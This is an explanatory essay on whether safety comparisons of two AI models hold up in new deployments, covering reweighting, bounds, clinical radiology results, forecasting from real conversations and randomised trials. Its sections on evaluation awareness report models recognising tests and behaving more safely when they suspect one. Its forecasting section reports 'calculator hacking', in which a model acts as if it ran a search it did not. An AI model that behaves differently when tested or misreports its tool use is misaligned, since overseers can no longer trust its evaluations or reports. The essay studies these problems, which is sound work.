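The 95% interval for A and B shows how much the result might change with another sample of scenarios from the same population, in which a quarter of the items are long conversations. It says nothing about a deployment where people use the models differently, such as a companionship app. Splitting the 400 items by kind of use shows why that matters:

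| | Both unsafe | Only A unsafe | Only B unsafe | A's rate | B's rate | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 single-request items | 4 | 2 | 20 | 2% | 8% | −6 points |
| 100 long-conversation items | 10 | 8 | 2 | 18% | 12% | +6 points |

Model A did better on single requests and worse in long conversations. It was 3 points ahead overall because the test had three times as many single requests as long conversations.

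### Reweighting the results

To estimate the difference in a deployment, the developer can weight each kind of use by how common it is there:

difference in deployment = sum over kinds of use of (deployed share × difference within that kind)

For the tested mix, the overall difference is 0.75 × (−6) + 0.25 × 6, or −3 points. If 60% of the deployment consists of long conversations, the difference is 0.40 × (−6) + 0.60 × 6, or +1.2 points, so A is less safe than B. The difference changes sign when long conversations make up 50% of the deployment.

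The formula is correct if the test includes every kind of use found in the deployment and the difference between the models within each kind is the same in the test and the deployment. The models' own rates can change as long as the difference doesn't. If users of the new app were more persistent and raised both models' rates by 5 points, A's disadvantage would still be 1.2 points. If they doubled every rate instead, the disadvantage would be 2.4 points, though the models' order would still flip at 50%.

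Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If long conversations make up 60% of use, each one in the test counts 2.4 times (0.60/0.25) and each single request counts 0.53 times, so the 25 long conversations determine most of the result. The next table assumes the same moderate clustering as before within each kind of use. The last column shows how many equally weighted scenarios would be about as informative, calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

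| Long conversations in deployment | A minus B | Standard error | 95% interval | Equivalent scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4.8 points | 2.2 points | −9.2 to −0.4 | 89 |
| 25% (as tested) | −3.0 | 2.2 | −7.3 to +1.3 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.7 | −5.4 to +5.4 | 75 |
| 60% | +1.2 | 3.1 | −4.9 to +7.3 | 60 |
| 90% | +4.8 | 4.4 | −3.9 to +13.5 | 31 |

More extreme weights make the estimate less precise. If only two of the 100 scenarios involved medical emergencies but these made up 40% of the deployment, each would count 20 times, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 12 equally weighted scenarios. Analysts sometimes cap such weights, which narrows the interval but pulls the estimate back towards the tested mix. It is better to choose scenarios that match the deployment. If 60 of the 100 scenarios were long conversations, the standard error for a deployment with 60% long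 conversations would be 2.3 points instead of 3.1.

The gap between the models differs by 12 points between the two kinds of use (standard error 5.5, p ≈ 0.03). This is moderate evidence that the gap depends on the kind of use, provided the developer planned this split and did not find it by trying many. Whether and where the models' order reverses is much less certain, because the data are compatible with a reversal at any share of long conversations above about 14%, or with no reversal.

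### Which differences between populations matter?

Medical researchers face the same problem when they apply a trial's results to patients unlike those who took part. In *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, Cole and Stuart (2010) reweighted a 1996 trial of HIV drugs with 1,156 participants to resemble the people infected with HIV in the United States in 2006. The estimated benefit shrank by 12%. Their method assumes the researchers have measured every characteristic that affects both who joined the trial and how well the treatment works. For A and B, conversation length is one such characteristic. If the language of the request or the age of the user is also one, reweighting by length alone would give the wrong answer.

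*Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) treats the question more generally, under the name transportability. The researcher draws a diagram of what causes what and marks where the two populations differ. The paper's rules then determine whether the available data are enough to calculate the effect in the new population and, if so, which formula to use.

The right formula depends on whether the model can influence the mix of uses. So far we have applied the same weights to A and B, which is correct if users decide how long to talk before they start using the model. But a more engaging model may lead to longer conversations. Suppose half of the conversations would be long with an average model, but 60% are long with A and 40% with B. A's unsafe rate is then 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 18%, or 11.6%, and B's is 0.60 × 8% + 0.40 × 12%, or 9.6%. With a shared mix of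 half and half, both rates would be 10%. A is 2 points worse only because people talk to it for longer, and a test with a fixed list of conversations can't measure this effect.

### When the mix of uses is unknown

Developers often don't know the weights. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), quotes an earlier finding that developers don't know how customers use their model unless the company deploying it monitors use and passes the information on. A developer who doesn't know the weights can report bounds instead of a single estimate.

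Ignoring sampling error, if long conversations make up 20% to 40% of the deployment, the difference is between −3.6 and −1.2 points, so A is ahead across the whole range. If the share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the difference is between −3.6 and +1.2 points, so either model could be ahead. Sampling error widens these bounds. For a share of 20% to 40%, the 95% intervals together run from −7.8 to +3.6 points.

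Bounds can also cover kinds of use that the test left out. Suppose 5% of the deployment consists of agent tasks, which the developer never tested, and the rest has the tested mix. In the worst case for A, it fails every agent task and B fails none. In the best case, the reverse is true:

lowest difference = 0.95 × (−3) − 0.05 × 100 = −7.9 points

highest difference = 0.95 × (−3) + 0.05 × 100 = +2.2 points

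Even a small untested share can therefore reverse the order. Without further assumptions, A's 3-point lead is secure only if untested uses make up less than about 2.9% of the deployment. If the developer has good reason to believe that neither model fails more than 20% of the untested tasks, the bounds on the difference narrow to −3.9 and −1.9 points. Stating this assumption lets readers judge it, whereas a single reweighted estimate would hide it.

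### Thirty-four models in six clinical settings

Models' rankings have also changed between settings in published tests. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in six conditions. A radiologist had labelled in advance the wrong answers that could lead to meaningful harm if a doctor acted on them, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error.

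| Condition | What the model received with the question | Average high-risk error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing | 12.0% |
| Clean evidence | A short explanation supporting the correct answer | 2.6% |
| Conflict evidence | The same explanation plus a distracting sentence | 3.5% |
| Standard retrieval | Passages from a radiology reference site | 9.6% |
| Agentic retrieval | A report that an AI system compiled from the same site | 10.3% |
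| Maximum context | As many retrieved passages as would fit | 10.6% |

Wind and colleagues report separate results for nine of the models in three of the conditions. Ranked by high-risk error rate, 11 of the 36 pairs of models changed order between closed-book questions and standard retrieval. Gemma-4-31B had the lowest rate closed-book, at 5.0%, but ranked sixth with retrieval, at 6.5%. Llama-3.3-70B went from 9.0%, tied for sixth, to 5.0%, tied for first. All 11 changes were among the six models that did best with retrieval. The other three had higher error rates than those six in both conditions.

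Many of these changes could be due to chance. With retrieval, the gap between Gemma and Llama is 1.5 points, or three questions. An exact McNemar test can't give a p-value below 0.25 for a net difference that small, however much the models' errors overlap. Wind and colleagues present their comparisons between conditions as descriptive, not as formal tests. The results are better evidence that Gemma's closed-book lead of eight questions did not carry over to retrieval than that Llama is safer with retrieval.

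They also conclude that clinical safety is a property of the deployment more than of the model. The condition accounted for 45% of the variance in high-risk errors, and the model family (such as Llama or Qwen) for only 8%. But these shares are little help in judging whether a comparison of two models holds in a new deployment. If every model's error rate changes by the same amount, the differences between models stay the same, so only the part of the variance that reflects different responses to the same change can reorder the models. The interaction between family and condition, which captures such differences between families, accounted for 4%. Some of the remaining 43% may come from models within a family responding differently, but it also includes stable differences between large and small models. The condition's share is also large partly because someone who knew the correct answers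 wrote the clean and conflict evidence, and no real deployment could offer such evidence.

Models' different responses show more clearly in the rate of dangerous overconfidence, which counts harmful wrong answers that a model gives consistently when asked repeatedly. The average rate was 8.0% both closed-book and with agentic retrieval, but with retrieval 14 models improved and 18 got worse. The absolute rates also depend on which radiologist labels the options. A second radiologist agreed on 59.8% of the high-risk labels and considered about twice as many options high-risk.

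The software around a model can matter as much as the information supplied with a question. In Anthropic's comparison of even-handedness, which of two Claude models scored higher depended on the setting. A fault in how a company runs a model can have a similar effect. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), on customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank, reports that simulated conversations exposed a server configuration missing the component that reads the model's tool calls. A comparison of models on that server would have measured the configuration as well as the models. A developer who tests model A with one company's software and model B with another's can't separate the effect of the model from that of the software. Reweighting doesn't help because the weights adjust only for kinds of use.

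### When a model recognises the test

The second condition for reweighting also fails if a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. The difference between the models can then change even if the deployment contains the same kinds of request as the test, in the same proportions. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

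*SayDo* (2026) looked for such statements in tests of models that control robots. In dangerous tasks with visible reasoning, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes where it acted step by step and saw the results. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. All three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

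The comparison doesn't show that suspicion made the models safer, because blatantly dangerous tasks may both look more like tests and be easier to refuse. *SayDo* finds no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes, and describes a model that suspected a test, guessed that it was supposed to pour a liquid, and poured it. Visible reasoning is also a poor basis for comparing models, because the GPT models in the study returned theirs too rarely for robust claims. A lack of recorded suspicion therefore doesn't mean that they suspected nothing.

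We can still work out how strong the effect would have to be to explain A's lead. Suppose that B never recognises a test, that A recognises some items, and that these items are otherwise like the rest. If A always behaved safely when it recognised a test, it would need to recognise a third of the items for its true rate to be 9%, the same as B's. If recognition reduced A's unsafe rate only by the proportion seen for DeepSeek (from 39 to 24), A would need to recognise about 87% of the items. A developer should therefore measure both how often each model recognises the test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. A developer could study the second by altering the model's internal activations so that it acts less as if it were being tested, as Hua and colleagues did in work that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites.

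Ordinary tests are easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.2's behaviour on standard tests and in real use. They asked separate copies of the model to classify complete transcripts. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of these judgements. A copy asked directly may notice more than a model busy with a task, so these figures measure what the model could detect, not how often it thought about being tested. GPT-5.2 also reasoned explicitly about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of its responses on alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

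### Tests built from real use

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, propose making the test out of real conversations:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Grade the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour and search them for new ones.
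4. Use the rate of each kind as a forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, measure the same rates in real use with the same graders.

A random sample reflects the mix of uses in the deployment it came from, so nobody has to list the kinds of use or estimate their shares. The sampled conversations also look real because they come from actual use. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the rates in the simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

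The researchers tested the forecasts on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, including sexual content and deceiving users about the use of tools. They mainly compared the simulation with a standard OpenAI test made up of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. When a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the standard test, which is close to chance. The standard test covers only nine of the categories, so these percentages are based on few cases.

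In this study, a random sample of real conversations predicted well whether a problem would become more or less common, while prompts selected because earlier models had failed them were almost useless for this. Sceptics are right to doubt that many existing safety tests predict behaviour elsewhere, but the weakness here came from the choice of prompts, and a better sample removed much of it.

The forecasts look less impressive when compared with a baseline that assumes every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but the baseline is necessarily wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows before a release which ones they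 will be. The simulation was more accurate in only three of the other nine. Forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated across all categories and releases (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but the baseline would probably correlate strongly too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

The largest error concerned what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They then had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment, using their imitation of the deployment's software. The model and the mix of uses were the same, so any gap between these responses and the real ones had to come from the software. Software differences explained most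 of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In this study, those differences caused more error than changes in how people used the model.

Such forecasts could easily put A and B in the wrong order if each had its own independent error of average size, because the average error was a factor of 1.75 and B's unsafe rate is only 1.5 times A's. Errors that affect both models equally cancel in the ratio, however, so the developer should run both through the same software on the same conversations. The method takes the earlier conversation as given, so it can't show whether people would talk to A for longer. Old conversations could also be unrepresentative if a new feature changed what people do with the model. Nor can the method detect failures too rare to appear in the sample.

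Because outsiders rarely have access to recent conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose to a factor of 2.4. The forecasts picked the model that would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance. Independent checks matter here because the study comes from the company that built the models. It also used the company's own AI graders for both the forecasts and the results after release, so their agreement shows only that the forecasts predicted what the graders would later flag. Any mistakes the graders made both times would go unnoticed.

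### Comparing models in use

After release, or during a limited trial, the developer can measure the difference directly by assigning users at random to A or B. Random assignment gives the two groups the same mix of users on average, so the developer doesn't need to reweight the data. The measured difference includes any effect the model has on how long people talk.

Without random assignment, the developer could easily mistake a difference in how the models are used for a difference in safety. Suppose customers choose A mainly for quick questions and B mainly for companionship, so that long conversations make up 10% of A's traffic and 90% of B's. With the rates from the test, A's unsafe rate in use would be 3.6% and B's 11.6%. A would appear 8 percentage points safer, although the two models would be equally safe with an even mix of uses. Comparing the weeks before and after a switch from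 B to A has a similar weakness, because other conditions can change at the same time. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, possibly because OpenAI also changed the standing instructions and other settings during that time.

The sampling unit in such a trial is the user, not the conversation. Suppose that unsafe responses occur in 60 of every 100,000 conversations with A and 90 of every 100,000 with B. If all conversations were independent, the developer would need about 131,000 conversations per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each user has 20 conversations and the intraclass correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, and the developer needs about 255,000 conversations, or 12,700 users, per model.

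The analyst must also decide whether to average over users or over conversations. Averaging over conversations gives heavy users more influence, and the two averages can favour different models if heavy users have mostly long conversations. The result applies to the people who used the service during the trial, and the difference may not hold after a launch in another country or the addition of a new feature.

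A trial with real users also exposes people to the less safe model, so it should come after testing and not replace it. Nubank, for example, first runs batches of 100 simulated conversations, each of which takes less than ten minutes, to catch faults before customers use a new agent. It then bases deployment decisions on results with real customers. A batch without failures is weak evidence by itself, since the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. For the most dangerous requests, such as those about weapons, a randomised trial is hardly acceptable, and the developer has to rely on tests in a closed setting.

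### What incident reports can add

Monitoring continues after any trial ends. Rao and colleagues base their report on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They say testing before release is mostly done in controlled settings that can't account for the conditions of real use. They call for monitoring to check whether systems behave as expected and to find unforeseen problems, but they found no settled standards for it. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, and several sources warned that detailed monitoring could invade users' privacy.

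Public databases of AI incidents are a tempting way to compare models, since anyone can count the entries. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that each database uses its own criteria for what to include, and one workshop participant complained that the recorded incidents depend heavily on news coverage. The number of reports for a model depends on three things:

number of reports = number of conversations × unsafe rate × chance that someone reports an unsafe response

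Suppose models A and B have the same number of conversations, and a database lists 40 incidents for A and 10 for B. If A is new and in the news, people might report 8% of its unsafe responses but only 1% of B's. A would then have given 500 unsafe responses and B 1,000, even though A has four times as many reports. Collecting reports for more years would not correct this bias.

A random sample of conversations, graded the same way for both models, avoids that bias and is a much better basis for comparing rates. Incident reports are more useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody thought to test. If several people reported that A gave dangerous advice while controlling their home heating, the developer would know that the deployment included a use missing from its 100 scenarios. It could then write scenarios for that use, test both models on them, and replace the wide bounds for untested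 uses with an estimate.
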